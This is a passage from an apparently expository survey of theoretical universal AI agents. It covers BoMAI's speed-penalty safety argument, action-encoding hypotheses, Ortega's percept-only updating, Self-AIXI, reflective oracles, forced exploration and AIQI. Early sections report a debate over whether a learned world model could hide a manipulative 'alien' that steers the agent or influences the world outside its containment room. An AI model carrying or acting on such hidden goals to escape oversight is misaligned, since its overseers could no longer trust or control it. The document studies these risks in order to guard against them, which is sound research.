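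The proof combines a lemma with an unproved premise, the Space Requirements Assumption. The lemma shows that, as β tends to zero, the probability tends to 1 that BoMAI eventually uses only models that need no more memory than a perfectly accurate one. The assumption states that any non-benign model that predicts accurately enough for the agent's actual behaviour needs more memory than the perfectly accurate model. Together they imply that, with a severe enough penalty, BoMAI very probably ends up using only benign models.

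In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) looked for evidence on the simpler claim that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They used a public leaderboard of learning agents for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks and games. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer, and the size of the environment by the number of variables that describe its state.

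Environments with more variables generally needed wider networks. A pendulum task with 3 variables needed a width of 8, two lunar-lander tasks with 8 variables needed 64 and 128, and a walking task with 24 variables needed 400. But a harder version of the walking task, also with 24 variables, needed 1,600, and a car task with only 2 variables needed 20, more than the pendulum task.

Cohen and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and inconclusive. They found no data on the comparison the assumption depends on, between an environment and a larger one that contains it. Another weakness is that several of these networks only choose actions or estimate their value, so their size is little evidence of how much memory is needed to predict an environment.

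### The debate over the design

Most of the online debate concerned the draft that penalized time, but several arguments apply to any such penalty. Wei Dai, a researcher, pointed out that a penalty applied once stays the same while a more accurate model's advantage grows with every episode, so BoMAI would end up with the most accurate model however severe the penalty. Cohen replied that the penalty only has to outweigh differences in program length between equally accurate models.

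Wei Dai also worried that the leading world model might be a program containing an alien that invents fast ways to predict the operator and later uses its predictions to influence the real world. This could happen if the real world is quantum mechanical, because an ordinary computer may then need exponential time to simulate it, and the true model would incur an enormous penalty for running time. Cohen answered that a program containing an alien has to do everything a plain predictor does and also run the alien, so it is slower and loses to the plain predictor.

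Wei Dai thought the alien might still win because describing a being that would discover a fast prediction method could take fewer bits than describing the method directly. If β were close enough to 1 for slow, accurate models to win in a reasonable time, the difference in speed between the two would hardly matter. Cohen thought that a general reasoner would always be slower than a program built for one task. Christiano replied that building in only the innermost loop of the calculation would recover nearly all of the lost speed. They did not resolve the disagreement.

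Choosing β is also difficult in practice. If β is very small, the leading model is little better than random noise, and the agent is useless. As β rises, the agent becomes more capable and at some point may become dangerous. Cohen proposed starting with a low β and raising it. Wei Dai objected that someone who doesn't know how wide the safe range is, or whether it exists, could raise β past it without noticing.

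Rohin Shah, another commenter, described a model that closely resembles an action-encoding hypothesis. It correctly predicts the results of any action the human mentor might take. For other actions, it immediately returns a reward of zero, except for those it is meant to steer the agent towards. BoMAI would never try the actions given zero reward, so this model could remain the most probable one forever. It also seems to save computation by not working out what those actions would do.

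Cohen replied that the prior counts only computation on the actions BoMAI takes, so the shortcut doesn't reduce the penalty. If the model selected actions by their effects outside the room, it would need extra computation, and the draft's assumptions would exclude it. Otherwise it would count as benign. The reply preserves the theorem but shows that "benign" guarantees little, because a benign model can be wrong about nearly every action that neither BoMAI nor the mentor has tried.

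Christiano questioned whether the theorem needed the penalty. Whenever a bad model makes the agent do something odd and the result contradicts the model, the model loses weight, so it can cause trouble only finitely many times. Cohen wanted a result that didn't depend on the agent trying dangerous actions and learning from the outcome. Neither approach guarantees anything about the period before the agent settles on good models. For that period, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument that BoMAI would learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

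### Applying the result to an agent's own actions

Cohen's reply about equally accurate models describes the case that matters for action-encoding hypotheses. The lemma also applies here, because its proof doesn't involve rooms or operators. The proof requires only that the combined weight of all more heavily penalized models shrink relative to the true model's weight as β falls. The same reasoning should therefore work for a single penalty on the number of steps per turn, though nobody seems to have published that version.

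The Space Requirements Assumption is much harder to apply to action-encoding hypotheses. It assumes that a model that isn't benign does extra work because it has to track the outside world as well as the room. Many action-encoding hypotheses do no extra work, as this comparison of earlier examples shows.

| Action-encoding hypothesis | Rival | Which needs more time or memory | Effect of a severe single charge |
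|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step simulation of the agent | Coarse model that reads the input | The simulation | Removes the simulation |
| Christiano's Model 2 | Model 1, which overwrites the simulated output | Model 1, very slightly | Slightly favours Model 2 |
| "The agent nearly always goes left, and right pays 0" | The same habit, but right pays 10 | Neither | None |

The two-tape machine would also give hypotheses a new way to encode the agent's actions. BoMAI fixes its plan at the start of each episode, so a model of a computable version of BoMAI could compute that plan between episodes, with unlimited time and memory, and copy only the plan onto the limited tape. A fixed list of 100 binary actions would take 100 cells, or 1,000 bits at 10 bits per cell. A plan that follows a simple rule would take fewer cells.

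A harsher penalty would increase that disadvantage but also slow down all other learning. Suppose the true model needs a million more cells than a crude one because it includes the people the agent deals with. At 10 bits per cell, the true model starts 10 million bits behind. If it predicts each episode 100 bits better, it catches up after 100,000 episodes. Until then, the agent plans with a model that leaves those people out.

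## Remedies that do not depend on running time

No penalty on time or memory can remove the hypothesis that the agent nearly always goes left and that going right yields 0, because the rival hypothesis that going right yields 10 takes just as long to run. To remove the first hypothesis, a designer has to change how the agent learns or acts. Several published agents include such a change, though mostly for other reasons, such as replacing planning with learning. The calculations that apply these agents to the left/right example and to Christiano's models are illustrations, not published results.

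### Updating on percepts alone

In the left/right example, the problem was that joint models got credit for predicting the agent's actions. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, keeps the joint models but gives them no credit for those predictions. He argues that the agent's actions are not evidence about which hypothesis is true, because the agent chose them.

Write h with the subscript <k for the history before step k. A hypothesis p gives a history of t steps the probability

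$$\nu_p(h) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \nu_p(a_k \mid h_{<k})\;\nu_p(e_k \mid h_{<k}\,a_k)$$

Ortega treats each action as an intervention, a term from Judea Pearl's theory of causation for setting a variable from outside instead of letting the model determine it. An action that the agent has imposed is certain, so its factor in the product becomes 1. Only the factors for percepts remain, and Bayes' rule gives

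$$w(p \mid h) \;\propto\; w(p) \prod_{k=1}^{t} \nu_p(e_k \mid h_{<k}\,a_k)$$

If the update leaves out the factors for the agent's actions, two programs that predict the same percepts but different actions always keep the same ratio of weights. If those factors were included, weight would shift towards the program that better predicted the agent's actions, even though the agent had learned nothing new about the world.

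After the agent has gone left 20 times, H1 (going right gives a reward of 10) still has 16 times the weight of H2 (going right gives 0). A reward maximiser that uses this rule therefore values going right at about 9.4 instead of 0.009, and the value would be the same after a million steps left. The agent goes right, receives 10 and refutes H2. It would go right even if H2 predicted that this would end all reward forever, because it would expect an average reward of 9.4 per step from going right and 5 from going left.

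The rule preserves the prior ratio, whether or not that ratio was sensible. If H2 had started with twice the weight of H1, the value of going right would be 3.3, and the agent would go left forever.

In joint AIXI, an exact simulation of the agent loses all its weight while the agent considers an action that the simulation rules out. Under this rule it keeps its weight, because Ortega requires every hypothesis to give a prediction after every finite history, including histories that the hypothesis rules out. A simulation like Christiano's Model 2 is still harmless, but one like Model 3, which predicts a reward for an untried output, can control the agent's choice, as in ordinary AIXI. Ortega notes that the agent can distinguish such hypotheses only by taking an action for which they predict different outcomes.

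The rule also has a drawback, because it removes an agent's reason to cooperate with an exact copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues want such agents to have that reason.

Ortega's own agent doesn't maximise reward. At each step it picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to the weights, and samples an action from that hypothesis's predictions of what the agent will do. After 20 lefts it would go right with about 47% probability, nearly all of it from the coin toss in H1. One step to the right would refute H2, but the agent would then keep tossing H1's coin and average 7.5 per step instead of 10. A hypothesis in which the agent always goes right predicts the same payments as H1, so its weight never rises relative to H1's.

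To teach the agent what to do, Ortega has the world demonstrate it. Whenever an action is due, a random gate decides whether the agent supplies it or the world does, and the agent can't tell in advance which will happen. An action that the world supplies is an observation, so it counts as evidence. If the world follows a deterministic rule, the expected number of times the agent departs from that rule is at most

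$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

where ρ is the probability that the agent has to act and w is the prior weight of the program that describes the world. For a 5,000-bit program and a fair gate, this allows about 3,470 mistakes over an unlimited number of turns. If the agent has to act 90% of the time, it allows about 31,200.

The proof fails if the agent can tell when it will have to act, or if the gate's decision depends on what the world would have done. Ortega adds that the theorem guarantees neither high reward nor safety; the agent learns to continue the demonstrated behaviour, whatever its consequences.

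A speed prior is more useful with this rule than in a joint model that counts actions as evidence, because a hypothesis that simulates the agent can't make up for the penalty on its running time by predicting actions. In the example of the agent that had read its own source code, the action-encoding hypothesis stays 10 bits behind its rival under the Kt prior as long as the ratio of their running times doesn't change. The speed prior still has no effect on H2 and hardly any on Model 3.

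### Letting the agent predict itself

In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, introduced Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its future actions where AIXI would plan them. It has two separate mixtures. The mixture ξ contains environments and learns from percepts, while the mixture ζ contains policies and learns from the agent's own actions. The score of an action, written Q, is the reward that the agent expects if it takes this action now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest score:

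$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_{a}\; Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

The agent estimates that this choice is at least as good as following ζ. The choice becomes part of the history, ζ learns to predict the improved behaviour, and later scores reflect the improvement. Repeatedly looking one step ahead might therefore eventually achieve as much as AIXI's full planning.

Because the two mixtures learn separately, a habit of going left doesn't change Self-AIXI's beliefs about what lies on the right. In the left/right example it again expects a payment of 9.4 for going right.

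But Self-AIXI can be wrong about how it will behave in unfamiliar situations, as in Wyeth's "sink or swim" island example. Suppose that staying is worth 5, reaching the other island 10 and drowning 0. If ζ assigns a probability below 1/2 to the agent swimming once it is in the water, the agent stays on the beach, so ζ never gets data on what the agent does in the water.

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's tends to zero, but only for an agent that is "sensible off-policy". This condition concerns the agent's shortfall, which is the best achievable value minus the agent's own value. The expected shortfall after the worst possible action must be at most 1 + α times the expected shortfall after the action the agent takes, with 1 + α below 1/γ. The discount factor γ is the number a reward is multiplied by for each step of delay. If γ is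 0.99, the expected shortfall after the worst action can be only about 1% larger than after the action the agent takes.

Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in exotic cases. Wyeth objects that the condition essentially assumes the conclusion. In the island example, the condition amounts to knowing that the agent would swim even though it has never been in the water.

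Catt and colleagues also compared an approximation of Self-AIXI with an existing approximation of AIXI. Both learned their environment with context tree weighting, which quickly averages over many simple predictors, and both ran 500 simulations of possible futures before each action. The approximation of AIXI used random actions in these simulations, while the approximation of Self-AIXI used the actions it predicted it would take. The table gives the average reward per step over the last 2,000 of 10,000 steps.

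| Task | AIXI approximation | Self-AIXI approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

Catt and colleagues treat the poker and rock-paper-scissors results as ties. The other differences are large, but each agent ran only once on each task. Both agents also took about 200 random actions, mostly near the start, so the experiment doesn't show whether self-prediction alone would lead an agent to try something new.

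The convergence theorem also requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be one of the policies in ζ, and Catt and colleagues gave no example of a policy class that contains it. Simply adding the policy to the class doesn't work, because this changes ζ, which changes the policy.

Reflective oracles solve this problem. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with a probability greater than q?", and the program may consult the same oracle. When the probability is exactly q, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents contradictions. For example, a program could ask whether it outputs 1 with a probability greater than 1/2 and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

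An agent can use the oracle to find which of two actions has the higher value, with ties broken at random. The agent is then a program with access to the oracle, so it belongs to the class of programs it reasons about. Meulemans and colleagues show that this gives Self-AIXI a class of policies that includes its own. They also prove that an alternative exists, the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can consult.

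Wyeth combined reflective oracles with a single joint mixture over actions and percepts. The resulting agent, self-reflective AIXI, scores an action by the total reward that the mixture predicts will follow it. This design doesn't assume that the agent will control its later actions. The robot at the nuclear disaster site could therefore learn to avoid the irradiated rooms without recalculating its past choices, which hardened AIXI has to do.

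Wyeth argues that, with reflective oracles, a joint mixture and Self-AIXI's pair of separate mixtures assign the same probabilities up to a constant factor. Either agent can therefore learn from experience what the other assumes from the start. But experience makes a constant factor unimportant only for the kinds of history that occur. For an action the agent never tries, the factor can still be decisive, as the 16 to 1 ratio between H1 and H2 is.

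Wyeth's broken theorem has the same problem. It assumed that the mixture gives at least 1 − δ of its weight to the true environment combined with the agent's real policy. The agent can still underestimate actions it never takes, because the hypothesis that describes the agent correctly gives those actions zero probability and so drops out when the agent considers one of them. Even if δ is 0.001, the prediction then comes entirely from the remaining 0.1% of the weight. Wyeth suggests that specially chosen "cooperative" oracles might repair the theorem, but doubts that it is true as stated.

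Meulemans and colleagues' embedded Bayesian agents also use joint models and the evidential rule. If the true combination of agent and world is among their hypotheses, the agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is approximately the best response to its own beliefs. An agent that goes left forever because it believes that going right yields 0 fits this description. Convergence to an embedded equilibrium, in which the policy is optimal given the true similarities between agents, requires additional conditions.

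A speed prior does not help against self-prediction when hypotheses can use a reflective oracle. With a single query to the oracle, a hypothesis can find out which of two buttons the agent is more likely to press without running the agent's algorithm. A speed prior is more useful in Self-AIXI without an oracle, which weights environments and policies separately. A designer could apply the speed prior only to the environments, which would penalize those that simulate the agent's computer without making it harder for the agent to learn a model of itself. This penalty would still have limits, because an accurate physical model may have to simulate that computer anyway.

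### Forcing occasional random actions

An agent that occasionally acts at random will find out what lies on the right and what it does in the water. Usually, the agent picks an action at random with a small probability τ at each step and otherwise takes the action with the highest score. If it has |A| actions, each has a probability of at least τ/|A|.

Wyeth considers a similar condition, in which some interference, such as noise in the agent's hardware, gives every action a fixed positive probability at every step. If the environment, policy and interference are all computable with the reflective oracle, the agent's predicted value for each action converges to the true value, given how the agent will actually behave afterwards.

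A standard bound for Bayesian prediction shows why the probability has to stay above a fixed level. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the expected errors of the mixture's predictions add up to at most log₂(1/w) bits over the whole history, where each error is the extra code length that the wrong probabilities would cost. If an action has a probability of at least p at every step, the expected errors in predicting what follows that action add up to at most

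$$\frac{1}{p}\,\log_2\frac{1}{w}$$

For a 1,000-bit hypothesis and an action with a probability of 1%, the total error over an unlimited number of steps is at most 100,000 bits, so the error per step must eventually become negligible. If the action's probability is zero, the total error has no limit.

In the left/right example with τ at 2%, an agent that prefers left goes right by chance about once in 100 steps. The first time it does so, it receives 10, which refutes H2 no matter how many lefts came before or whether the agent counts its actions as evidence. From then on it prefers right, and its random lefts lower its average reward by about 0.05 per step. Untried sequences of actions take much longer to test. With the same τ, a particular series of five actions that the agent doesn't prefer has one chance in 10 billion of occurring on any attempt.

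Forced exploration also makes the off-policy assumption unnecessary for Self-AIXI, as Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove. Their argument uses two measures of how far the agent falls short. The one-step gap δ₁ is what it could gain by choosing its next action better and then behaving as usual. The total gap δ∞ is what it could gain by switching to the best possible policy for good. The two are related by

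$$\delta_\infty(h) \;\le\; \delta_1(h) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_\infty(h\,a'\,e')\big]$$

where a′ is the action for which switching to the best policy afterwards would gain the most, and the average is over the percepts e′ that might follow.

Applying the inequality L times leaves a sum of one-step gaps and a remainder of at most γ^L. To make the total gap small, the one-step gaps have to be small along a path that the agent may not normally follow. The random actions ensure this by letting the agent's estimates become accurate there too. The agent's hypotheses must still include the true environment and its own policy, and because the agent never stops acting at random, it only comes within some ε of the best value. The result doesn't repair Wyeth's theorem, which is about an agent that doesn't have to explore.

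Exploration can lose the agent far more than 0.05 per step. If going right really does end all reward, an agent that goes right by chance 1% of the time has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps and is almost certain to do so within 1,000. Catt and colleagues rejected some stricter definitions of optimality as too strong, remarking that agents that satisfy them "die with certainty". Under the definition that Kim and Lee use, an agent still counts as optimal after such a disaster, because it is compared with the best policy from the present moment on, and no policy can earn anything by then.

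A guarantee this strong still requires some randomness. Kim and Lee cite a theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can come within ε of the best value in every environment if ε is below 1/4.

The agent's hypotheses must also be unable to predict when an action will be random. If the percepts reveal this, a hypothesis can predict that going right yields a reward of 10 on steps where the action is random and 0 on all others. That hypothesis would fit every observation, and the agent would never choose to go right. A pseudorandom generator creates the same problem, and a speed prior does little to prevent it.

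True randomness also reduces Model 2's 10,000-bit advantage if the agent updates on percepts alone, but only slowly when exploration is rare. Eliminating the advantage takes about 13 million choices if the agent takes its less favoured action once in 20,000 steps, compared with 124,000 if it takes that action 1% of the time.

A speed prior would slightly weaken the limit on errors, because the true program's penalty grows with its running time. If the 1,000-bit program takes a million steps per turn, its Levin cost after a million turns is about 1,040 bits, so the limit for the 1% action rises from 100,000 bits to 104,000. The average error still tends to zero. But the published convergence proofs assume that the true hypothesis has a fixed positive weight, so they don't apply directly to a speed prior.

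### Learning action values without a world model

*A Model-Free Universal AI* is mainly about Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), an agent that has no model of the world. AIQI predicts only its return, which is the discounted sum of its rewards over the next H steps. Each of its hypotheses is a return-predictor, which takes the history and a possible action and gives a probability for every possible return, with returns rounded down to one of M levels. AIQI averages these predictions, weighted by how well each return-predictor has done so far, and takes the action with the highest expected return, without simulating the future or planning. With probability τ, it takes a random action instead.

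The return from a step includes that step's reward and the rewards of the next H − 1 steps, so the agent can't yet check its most recent predictions. Kim and Lee solve this by giving the agent N mixtures of return-predictors, with N at least H, and using them in rotation. Each mixture predicts only every N steps, so the return it last predicted is known by its next turn.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI, with suitable settings, eventually comes within any chosen ε of the best possible value and stays there, provided that the true return-predictor is among its hypotheses. That predictor depends on AIQI's own policy, because returns depend on what the agent does later. A reflective oracle is again one way to construct a class of hypotheses that contains it. If several such agents interact, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain much by changing its policy alone.

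The settings in the theorem are demanding. If values lie between 0 and 1, ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the proof uses a τ of at most one in 10,000, at least 10,000 levels of return, a horizon of at least 917 steps and at least 1,307 mixtures. With two actions and the highest permitted τ, the agent tries its less favoured action about once in 20,000 steps. The chance that it does so on two given steps in a row is one in 400 million.

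AIQI's hypothesis class still contains the programs a designer would want to exclude. For example, the return-predictor "left returns 5 and right returns 0" is as short and fast as the correct one. Another return-predictor could simulate the universe, as Model 2 does, and add up the rewards without using the action it receives. A version of Model 3 could predict a high return for an action the agent has never taken.

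AIQI is protected from action-encoding hypotheses because it updates on returns, which gives a hypothesis no credit for predicting actions, and because it takes random actions, which eventually test the high or low returns the hypothesis predicts. Self-AIXI with forced exploration has the same protection even though it has a world model, so leaving out the world model doesn't seem to help against these hypotheses.

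Leaving out the world model also creates a weakness when another policy supplies the data. Kim and Lee prove this with a game that, in its shortest version, has episodes of two steps. Pressing button 1 twice earns a reward of 1. Pressing button 1 and then another button earns nothing, and starting with any other button earns, for example, 0.27. The policy that supplies the data sometimes starts with button 1 but presses it again only 13% of the time. AIQI learns that starting with button 1 earns 0.13 on average, so it prefers to start with another button. An agent with a world model could learn the rules from the same data and press button 1 twice. AIQI's convergence theorem doesn't apply because it requires the agent to generate its own history.

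Kim and Lee also compared a practical version of AIQI with the approximation of AIXI on rock-paper-scissors, poker and the 4×4 grid, running each experiment eight times. AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time, largely because it doesn't search through simulated futures. The AIXI approximation can play optimally, but it needs orders of magnitude more computation. The experiments don't test the theorem closely, since they set N equal to H and the proof needs a larger N.

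A speed prior would give more weight to return-predictors that store a rule, relative to those that simulate hundreds of future steps. It would penalize return-predictors that run the agent's algorithm, but also those that work out the real consequences of an unfamiliar action.
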